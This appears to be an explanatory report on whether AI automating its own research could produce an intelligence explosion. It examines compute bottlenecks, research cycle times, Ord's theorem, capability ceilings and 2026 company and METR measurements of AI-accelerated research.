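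But better researchers can get more out of each experiment by fixing bugs before a test starts, dropping weak ideas, using smaller models and stopping a test once the result is clear. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs a firm uses when their relative price changes by one per cent. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a fixed amount of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute sets a maximum speed for research, regardless of how many AI researchers there are.

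Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this maximum speed assuming that labour and compute start out equally important. The table adds the same formula's result for a thousandfold increase in labour.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up | Speed-up with 1,000 times the labour | Further gain from 1% more labour |
|---|---|---|---|
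| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.001% |
| 0.71 | 6 | 5 | 0.06% |
| 0.83 | 32 | 10 | 0.2% |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 18 | 0.33% |
| 1 | none | 32 | 0.5% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law when half the work cannot be sped up. Researchers at Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing and argued that a software-driven explosion would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

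Forethought argues that AI research is more flexible than a factory. The factory estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, so it is risky to apply them to a thousandfold change. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. Over longer periods, firms reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful, which brings the elasticity closer to 1.

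These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 0.7, but they don't establish a better one. Forethought thinks the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, based mainly on Forethought's view that it's implausible for unlimited superintelligent researchers to speed up progress less than tenfold.

Forethought also concludes that a shortage of compute probably wouldn't block the early stages of an explosion, because research speeds up considerably anywhere in this range. But whether growth accelerates depends on the last column of the table. With an elasticity of 0.83, one per cent more labour raises research speed by 0.5 per cent at the start but by only 0.2 per cent after labour has grown a thousandfold. The returns to research, r, would then have to exceed 5 for growth to accelerate, up from 2. The loop could therefore stop accelerating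 well before research reached its maximum speed, though research would still be about ten times as fast as at the start.

### Cheaper experiments

That calculation assumes a fixed number of experiments, but Forethought points out that if training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that level. Labour and experiments would both rise with efficiency, so the ceiling would disappear and r would only have to exceed 1.

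A sceptic can reply that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, and that the compute these require doesn't fall. Forethought answers that researchers may be able to learn from much smaller tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. It adds that over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer of these large experiments, yet algorithms kept improving.

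The historical point is strong evidence that progress doesn't require a growing number of large experiments, but weaker evidence about a world with fixed hardware, because researchers over those ten years kept moving to larger models. In their original report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson concede that researchers may have found easy improvements at each new scale, and that this source of progress would end if hardware stopped growing. They lower their best-guess range for r from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2, which includes values on both sides of the threshold, and they call the question open.

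Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of progress that depends on scale. Suppose capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more compute. But they note that companies may have developed algorithms for large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. With fixed compute, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small training runs.

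Forethought's later note gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone could, within a year, match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. A range this wide seems appropriate given how little anyone has measured.

### What AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution for AI research directly. They used 27 annual observations in total from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace labour with compute should buy much more compute per employee, so they compared changes in relative prices with changes in research compute per employee.

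Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which would make them good substitutes. Their other model, which assumes that companies need experiments close in size to their largest models, gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. Growth could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

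The same purchases support different conclusions in the two models. The price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. But the largest AI models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

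Neither estimate is reliable. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report about OpenAI's 2024 spending and assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. The estimates would be the same for any constant fraction, but both could be wrong if the fraction changed over time. The assumption is a bigger problem for the second model because it keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the estimate of −0.10 depends entirely on how the number of employees changed.

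The basic estimate also depends heavily on the data and method. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, using only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with another way of calculating the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, though only by about one standard error. Companies may also have bought more compute because larger models proved useful, not because compute became cheaper. The study is a sensible first attempt, but it leaves the elasticity almost as uncertain as before.

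### Chips, power and the movement of data

Chips and electricity are the closest counterparts to an animal's food. AI may help design a better chip, but someone still has to manufacture it, house it in a data centre and supply it with power. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. They also note that spending on AI may eventually grow faster than the economy can support. If better software always needs more chips, construction and investment limit how fast self-improvement can go.

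Moving data is the closest counterpart to the circulation of blood. Chips that train a model together repeatedly have to exchange results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each training step takes 1,000 seconds of computing on a single chip and that a group of chips of any size needs 0.1 seconds to exchange results. A step takes 1.1 seconds on 1,000 chips, 0.2 seconds on 10,000 and 0.11 seconds on 100,000. The last tenfold increase in chips makes training only 1.8 times as fast.

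This limit applies mainly to training a single model. A company can run more copies of a finished model without much extra communication if the copies work on separate problems. Engineers can also redesign the connections between chips or write algorithms that exchange less data, whereas an animal can't redesign its blood vessels as it grows.

### Too many similar researchers

Duplicated work may be a bigger problem for AIs doing research than for human researchers, because copies of the same model are likely to have similar ideas and miss the same things. Tadepalli criticises models of research in which enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

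An experiment by METR supports his criticism. According to Cunningham and colleagues, METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. When human contributors did this work, each one per cent gain in speed cost roughly $2,500 in labour. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, so the exact figures mean little, but they suggest that running the same agents for longer is a poor substitute for using better ones.

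### Practice on real problems

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that even fully automating AI research wouldn't quickly produce AI that is good at everything. He thinks an AI needs a supply of problems to learn from, and that most of them come from slow contact with the real world. Books about negotiation don't record every step of a real negotiation, so learning from them is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Programming is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself.

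Reed considers several ways round this. AI might learn to need far fewer examples, but he replies that this doesn't help if no relevant examples exist. It might practise in simulations, but its developers couldn't be sure that what worked there would work in reality. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known programming test. Some information, such as which product customers will prefer, doesn't exist until they choose. AI might also learn on the job, but Reed argues that developers would need varied real problems to find out which learning method works best.

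His argument is most convincing for skills that depend on other people's choices or on slow physical processes. It is less convincing about learning on the job, because he doesn't show that games, software and simulations are too limited to test a learning method. An AI that needed only a few examples might learn a skill from brief real-world experience, and thousands of copies could share what they learned. But running a thousand trials at once wouldn't shorten the wait for a medical treatment that takes two years to show its effects.

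Reed's argument also leaves much of the feedback loop intact, because AI research is largely writing code and measuring the results. Cunningham and colleagues derive separate conditions for acceleration in these narrow abilities and in broad ones. Suppose the loop's total elasticity is 1.2, so algorithms improve at an accelerating rate. Suppose also that, as real-world data runs short, the response of broad capability to better algorithms weakens by 0.3 per cent for every 1 per cent that algorithms improve. The total for broad capability is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so its growth slows even while algorithms accelerate.

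The gap might not last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system could discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use, which would quickly make it more broadly capable. AI could also help create training tasks, and the loop would then produce some of its own data.

### What carries over from biology

The 3/4 power comes from the way blood vessels branch to fill a body. An animal stops growing because the supply to each cell falls as the body grows, but the cell's needs don't. Software has no close counterpart to the branching vessels or to these cell needs, so biology gives no reason to expect p = 3/4 for AI.

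Bacteria are a better guide. Their exponent is lower on a plate than in a flask because fewer of them can reach the food, an input they don't produce. AI's exponent should also fall if research labour grows faster than the experiments, chips or data it needs.

However, better software can make some of these inputs go further. A second litre of broth lets bacteria double once more. For AI, doubling a program's efficiency has much the same effect as buying a second set of chips to run it. It may also double the number of useful experiments, if small ones are informative enough. But more efficient software doesn't build a chip factory or shorten a two-year medical trial. The more AI's progress depends on such things, the more closely its growth should resemble that of bacteria running out of food.

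## What do the length of each cycle and the ceiling on capability do to the growth?

Waiting for a chip factory or a medical trial slows self-improvement even when no input runs out. An improvement can't speed up research until someone has built it, tested it and put it to use. The growth law, dA/dt = k A^p, leaves out this wait and assumes that every tiny gain speeds up research immediately. Ord shows that the law's singularities depend on this simplification.

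### Growth in steps

If a microphone is 30 metres from its speaker, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so a feedback howl gets louder in steps of that length. The steps are too short for most people to notice, and a smooth equation describes the howl well. AI also improves in steps, but some of them last months or years.

Suppose each cycle of research takes a month and adds A² to capability A. Starting from 1, capability is 2 after one month, 6 after two, then 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If growth were continuous instead, with dA/dt = A² and t in months, capability would reach infinity after one month. With monthly cycles it never does, because only a finite number of cycles can finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount. This holds for any finite gain per cycle, however large, as long as the cycles have a minimum length.

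A fixed cycle time rules out a singularity but still allows growth far faster than exponential. Few smooth equations produce such growth without a singularity, and the main example is dA/dt = A log A. With fixed cycles, it is the normal result whenever the gain per cycle grows more than proportionally with capability.

Ord warns against confusing cycle time with doubling time. In the example, the doubling time falls from a month to less than three days, while every cycle still takes a month. Someone who tracked only the doubling time might wrongly conclude that a singularity was close.

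### Ord's theorem

Let Tₙ be the length of the nth cycle and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without bound

Capability can grow without limit in a finite time only if the cycles shorten fast enough that their total length is finite, and the gains do not shrink so fast that their total is also finite. If the total length of the cycles is infinite, only finitely many of them finish by any given date. If the total gain is finite, capability never exceeds the starting level plus that total.

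Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme systems, in both of which the first cycle takes a year. In the first system, later cycles take 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. These cycle times add up without limit, though slowly (a million cycles take 14.4 years), so there is no singularity. In the second, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. The cycle times add up to about 100.6 years and the gains add up without limit, so capability reaches infinity in that time.

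Over any realistic period, though, the system without a singularity grows far more. If both start at A = 1, the capability of the system without a singularity is a number with 620 digits after about two years, while the other has reached only about 1,800 one minute before its singularity. Ord acknowledges that his categories depend on what happens at infinity and hopes they will still be useful for real systems. The gap between these figures is a reason to use the categories carefully, since whether a model has a singularity can tell us very little about how much capability will rise in the next ten years.

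### Solomonoff's four years

Ord's simplest example of shrinking cycles comes from Ray Solomonoff, and Chalmers traced the idea of a "speed explosion" to him. If AI takes over the work of making computers faster, each doubling of computer speed halves the time needed for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) expected self-improving AI to arrive between 1991 and 2045.

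The roboticist Hans Moravec reached a similar result with different equations. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that each fixed addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies the speed of computers, V, by the same factor, so that V = e^W. While people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers take over and add knowledge in proportion to their speed, then dV/dt = V², which has p = 2 and a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) writes that he was surprised that just raising the exponent from 1 to 2 was enough to produce a singularity.

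The programmer Hal Finney, whom Robin Hanson quotes in *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999), objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating so many computers. He was probably right, but the singularity remains even if knowledge grows only as the square root of computer speed, because p is still 1.5. Moravec's more doubtful assumption is that each addition to knowledge always brings the same percentage gain in speed. In Jones's model, this would mean that β is zero and ideas never get harder to find.

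A minimum cycle time changes the result even if every other assumption holds. The table shows Solomonoff's example with and without a one-month minimum.

| Doublings completed | Months taken, no minimum | Months taken, one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 47.95 | 51.5 |
| 17 | just under 48 | 58.5 |
| 40 | just under 48 | 81.5 |

The two versions are identical for the first five doublings. After that, the version with a minimum cycle length doubles every month, growing exponentially by a factor of about 4,000 a year. Its growth exponent has dropped from 2 to 1, although each cycle still achieves as much as before. If each cycle instead added a fixed amount, growth would become linear once the cycles stopped getting shorter. A sceptic who expects growth to end up exponential or linear could therefore be right, but that growth could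 still be extremely fast.

### How long real cycles take

AI developers can improve their systems in many ways, and the cycle times range from seconds to decades. The table combines Ord's examples with estimates from Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

| What AI improves | Rough cycle time |
|---|---|
| Scaffold (the program that gives a model tools and instructions) | seconds |
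| Post-training (adjustments after the main training run) | a day to months |
| Pretraining (the main training run) | about three months |
| Chip technology | many months |
| Number of chip factories | years |
| A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines | decades |

Ord expects an AI that keeps redesigning its own scaffold to make some progress and then stall, because the model inside stays the same. So the short cycles at the top of the table don't mean that AI as a whole can improve every few seconds. Ord also thinks every kind of improvement probably has some minimum time. This seems likely, but it leaves open whether the minimum for training a new model is a month or an hour.

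Forethought measures AI progress by effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, or a thousandfold every three years. Since developers can make and test some post-training improvements in a day, Forethought thinks effective compute could conceivably double daily. A thousandfold rise would then take ten days, about a hundred times faster than now. Forethought presents this as a theoretical limit and expects such quick improvements to run out eventually, leaving training time as the main constraint.

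Burtsev shows how a delay restrains a loop that amplifies itself. When R, his ratio of feedback to rising difficulty, is above 1, a laboratory's lead over its expected path grows. If τ is the delay before an improvement makes research more productive, then however fast the laboratory works, the growth rate of that lead can't exceed

ln(R)/τ

The delay and R limit how fast the lead can grow, because an advance has to pass through the whole development process before it contributes to the next one, and each pass multiplies the lead by at most R. With R = 1.1 and a delay of six months, the lead grows by at most 21 per cent a year. With a delay of one month, it can roughly triple in a year. Hiring more researchers or buying more chips can bring growth closer to the limit, but only a shorter delay or a higher R can raise it. The limit applies to the lead, not to the speed of progress along the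 expected path.

### Time to retrain

Training is the longest unavoidable wait in most accounts of software self-improvement. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow progress. Its middle estimate is that, without retraining, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, which means p = 1.2 in the growth law.

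If each new system also needs training, developers must also halve the training time to double the pace. They can do this by using one doubling of training efficiency to finish sooner rather than to train a more capable model. Doubling the pace then takes six doublings of software instead of five, and p falls to about 1.17. If the pace would otherwise have doubled with every doubling of software, retraining lowers p more, from 2 to 1.5. In both cases p stays above 1, so Forethought concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration but not prevent it.

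Forethought's spreadsheet models show a larger delay, because they start when training runs are long and AI has already made software progress about ten times faster. The table gives the months from full automation of AI research until software efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
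|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs get shorter beforehand or improvements that don't require retraining are large. How much retraining matters therefore depends partly on whether automation arrives suddenly or gradually enough for companies to shorten their training runs first.

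In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson describe how training runs could keep shrinking. Suppose a run takes 60 days and AI makes training 30 times as efficient. Developers could make the next run a third as long and still train a model with ten times as much effective compute. If they could repeat this forever, the runs would take 60 days, 20 days, 6.7 days and so on, and infinitely many would fit into 90 days.

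But they would need another 30-fold gain in efficiency each time. If training can become at most a trillion times as efficient, they could repeat the step only eight times, and the last run would take 13 minutes. The cycle would probably stop getting shorter well before that, because some training steps have to happen in sequence. Forethought notes that retraining could slow an explosion much more if developers can't split the work among enough chips. Its conclusion that growth would still accelerate despite retraining is reasonable for the early stages, but less secure once training takes days, because further reductions would depend on parts of the process that may not get any faster.

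### Where the ceiling might be

Even if cycles could shrink indefinitely, capability would eventually reach a limit, and Ord lists several candidates. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best program for the same hardware. Training data may lack knowledge that people never put into words. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and couldn't reliably predict chaotic systems. An explosion might also stall much earlier because of weaknesses in the AI that started it, so Ord cautions against assuming it would end in near-perfect rationality.

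Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillion times, before reaching physical limits. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives 13 in its summary but 12 in its detailed estimates.

Forethought bases its estimate on the computation needed for learning. It assumes that an advanced future model will take about 10^29 operations to train, while a human brain performs about 10^24 over a lifetime of learning. If each operation is equally useful, AI could become five orders of magnitude more efficient just by matching the brain. Forethought adds another four to ten for improvements on the brain, because people spend little of their time on focused study and evolution had to build brains from living tissue by blind search. The total is 9 to 15 orders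 of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

The top of that range is a million times the bottom, so it hardly matters whether the summary gives 12 or 13. The range would fall to between 7 and 13 if the first AI able to automate research took only 10^27 operations to train. The step from the brain to the physical limit is mostly judgement, and Forethought calls the analysis a rough research note. But it gives a good reason to doubt that the ceiling lies just above human level, since there is no obvious reason why evolution should have found the best way to learn.

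If the recent relationship between effective compute and capability continues, Forethought equates a trillionfold rise in effective compute from better software to about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. This would be a very large advance, but not a trillionfold rise in capability.

Hardware offers more room to improve, but with longer cycles. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that chips using the current kind of technology could do about 200 times as much work per unit of energy. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. At roughly ten erasures per operation, the ceiling is 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about six orders of magnitude above today's 10^13. Building more chips could add another five orders of magnitude using solar power on Earth, and nine more using all the energy the Sun gives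 off.

In practice, the supply of hardware is a ceiling that rises over time. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, going from AGI to superintelligence takes 11.8 years if compute is plentiful. He then assumes, purely for illustration, that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that the supply grows at a continuous rate of 25 per cent a year. If the supply is only twice what AGI needs when the software reaches AGI level, it must still grow 50-fold, which takes 15.6 years.

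### How a ceiling affects growth before AI reaches it

Acceleration can end long before capability reaches its ceiling. Eth and Davidson note that the returns to research, r, must fall to zero at the ceiling, where no amount of effort produces further progress. Suppose r starts at 1.5 and falls by the same amount with each order of magnitude of capability gained, reaching zero after 12. It drops below 1, the threshold for acceleration with full automation, after four orders of magnitude. If the ceiling is five orders of magnitude away instead, r drops below 1 after 1.7. The distance to the ceiling therefore affects both whether an explosion can begin and how far it can go.

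The minimum cycle time determines how much the height of the ceiling affects the schedule. Matching the brain's efficiency would require about 17 doublings, and reaching Forethought's central estimate would require about 40. In Solomonoff's original example, the 23 doublings between those levels take about 16 minutes in total. With a minimum cycle of one month, they take almost two years.

### Phases of an explosion

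Ord uses the two limits to describe a likely course for an intelligence explosion. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, cycles shorten and the percentage growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much faster machine pace. Finally, capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

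Some of these phases might not happen. If the ceiling in Solomonoff's example were only 30 times the starting level, capability would reach it before the cycles shrank to a month, and there would be no exponential growth at machine pace. That phase also requires every cycle to bring the same percentage gain, which Ord finds plausible but gives little evidence for. If ideas get harder to find and the gains shrink, growth will slow as soon as the cycles stop getting shorter. If more capable AI finds larger improvements each time, growth will stay super-exponential for longer, though without a singularity.

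There could also be more than one plateau. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows. AI later improves chips and helps build more of them, which starts a new acceleration that is slow at first because the cycles are longer. A slowdown in software would therefore not prove that the whole process had ended.

Capability could rise dangerously fast without any of these accelerating phases. Ord expects that even a plain tenfold speed-up would accelerate work on AI's capabilities more than safety research or society's ability to respond. A law that took two years to pass would arrive after 20 years' worth of progress at today's pace. If companies released new models every six months, each would represent a five-year jump, leaving fewer chances to learn from the problems of less capable systems. A company three months behind its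 rival would be two and a half years behind at today's pace.

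## What has been measured, and what evidence would settle the question?

In 2026, AI companies began publishing figures on how much of their research AI does, and in November an outside evaluator reported on one company after seeing its internal data. The figures leave little doubt that a feedback loop exists, but they are much weaker evidence on whether the loop is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

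### What the companies report

The table lists the main figures. The figures on code come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports the share of research that Claude leads, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, gives the figures on research tasks.

| Measure | Change | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's new code written by Claude | a few per cent in early 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Activity |
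| Code added per Anthropic engineer per day | eightfold from 2024 to spring 2026 | Activity |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August | Activity |
| Speed-up Claude achieves on a fixed piece of training code | 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026 | Skill at one task |
| OpenAI research tasks of 2–4 hours that agents complete | 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October | Skill at many tasks |
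| OpenAI research tasks of 4–8 hours that agents complete | 13% to 35% over the same months | Skill at many tasks |

All these figures are self-reported, and none measures how fast new models get better. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts quantity and ignores quality. Writing code faster can also move the delay elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic. At Google, AI writes more than 75 per cent of production code, but only 11.9 per cent of proposed changes involved little human interaction, according to 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese-language survey of self-improvement research.

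The share of research that Claude leads, which Anthropic puts at 26 per cent, is a more relevant measure. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. To estimate the share, the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude graded the results, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes. If Claude tends to overrate its own part, the estimate is too high. Even if the grades are right, 26 per cent of the work could account for much more or much less than 26 per cent of the progress.

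The tests of skill are stronger evidence. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make Anthropic's training code four times as fast, so a 52-fold speed-up is far more than a person could achieve in a working day. But the AI did not choose the goal or the measure of success. Skill also varies a lot between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

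In September, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) took a sceptical view of recursive self-improvement. The question in the title is still fair, because a company can complete more tasks without improving its models any faster.

### What researchers say AI is worth to them

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, than without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found that the answers provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately. METR's own survey of technical workers produced estimates between 1.4 and 2 times.

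OpenAI asked what researchers would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. Suppose that people account for a third of research effort and compute for the rest, roughly the split of spending used earlier. Losing 40 per cent of the people would then cut output by 16 per cent, and losing 30 per cent of the compute would cut it by 21 per cent. If the agents' benefit just offsets these losses, they raise a team's output by only 19 to 27 per cent.

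This need not contradict the fourfold figure, because people who write code four times as fast may still wait for the same experiments. But it shows that a gain in personal productivity can be much larger than the resulting gain in research progress.

### An outside estimate of the pace

METR spent 11 weeks examining confidential research, interviews and results from unreleased models at Anthropic. It found that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but stressed that this share was uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year. It concluded that AI could not yet, on its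 own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

This is the best evidence so far, because it concerns progress and comes from outside the company, but it is imprecise. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a plausible range for the speed-up of about 1.3 to 3. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the most useful evidence, shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public. The redactions matter most for the 80 per cent figure, because outsiders can't check how METR arrived at it.

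METR based the estimate on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score from any company on that index has risen fairly steadily since 2024, by about 14 points a year according to Epoch AI's count in September 2026. A company can speed up even if the highest score doesn't rise faster, for instance because the company started behind and caught up. METR also saw results from models that the public had not seen. The two findings are therefore compatible, but anyone who generalises from Anthropic to the whole industry has to explain why the industry's highest score is still rising at a nearly constant rate.

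*AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) argues that a doubling of the overall pace understates the effect on research, because AI doesn't directly give a company more chips. This is right, and a rough calculation shows by how much. It assumes that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, and that the index responds equally to both. If the overall pace rises 1.9-fold while compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve about 3.1 times as fast as before. Across METR's range for the overall pace, the algorithmic speedup is 1.7 to 5.7 times.

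### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in terms of single points on the Epoch index. Among past models, ten times the training compute goes with a score about 15 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues assume that ten times the algorithmic efficiency would bring the same gain, so one point takes roughly 15 per cent more efficiency. They also put the returns to research, r, at 1, so each 15 per cent gain in efficiency requires about 15 per cent more research effort to keep the percentage growth rate from falling. A model that is one point better supplies all of that extra effort if it makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

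The elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency is about 6.5, so the threshold is 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

The estimate of the real figure starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at the time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and one found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, it rose about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold rise.

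The strength of the loop is the product of the three numbers: returns to research, the response of the index to efficiency, and the response of research to the index. With 9 per cent written as a continuous rate of 0.087, the product is 1 × 6.5 × 0.087 = 0.56, which is below the threshold of 1. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Strength of loop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
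| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.18 |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 0.21 |
| The index responds only two-thirds as strongly to efficiency | 0.38 |
| Staff became twice as productive, not four times | 0.28 |
| Staff became eight times as productive | 0.84 |
| Staff became four times as productive but supply only a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 |

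Both changes that push the loop over the threshold are plausible. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. AI's usefulness to researchers has clearly grown faster recently, so an average over 16 points understates the current response. But the fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes people's work rather than all of research. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and staff supply only a third of the effort, the loop's strength is 0.39.

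Returns to research (r) may also have changed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Running these models adds to research effort, so r has fallen unless efficiency gains have sped up to match.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably below the threshold but getting stronger. METR records that two of them, in a note on the paper, describe the calibration as very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their caution seems right. The loop was probably below the threshold during the period they studied, but some reasonable assumptions in the table put it above.

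### Does a doubled pace mean the loop has passed the threshold?

METR's result might seem to show that Cunningham and colleagues' estimate is already out of date. In fact the two fit together well. A loop below the threshold still speeds up growth as long as people, chips and budgets keep growing. In the same model, if those inputs keep growing at their old rates, a loop of constant strength s eventually makes capability grow

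1/(1 − s)

times as fast as it would without AI's help. This is the amplifier formula again. With s = 0.56, capability ends up growing 2.3 times as fast. METR's 1.9 corresponds to a strength of 0.47, and its whole range, from 1.3 to 3, corresponds to strengths between 0.23 and 0.67.

So a doubling of the pace is about what a loop well below the threshold would produce. It doesn't prove that the loop is below the threshold, because the formula gives the speed-up after growth has settled, and a loop above the threshold would also pass through 1.9 on its way up. Over the next few years, Anthropic's pace should level off at around twice the old one if the loop stays at 0.5, whereas it should keep rising if the loop is above 1, even if budgets stop growing.

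### Why a rising curve can't decide the matter

Suppose a company gets no help from AI, and its research effort doubles every year while its training compute triples. Then investors provide more money, and research effort triples every year while training compute grows fivefold. With returns to research of 1, efficiency eventually grows as fast as effort. The company's score on the index then rises 1.5 times as fast as before, which looks on a graph like the start of an intelligence explosion.

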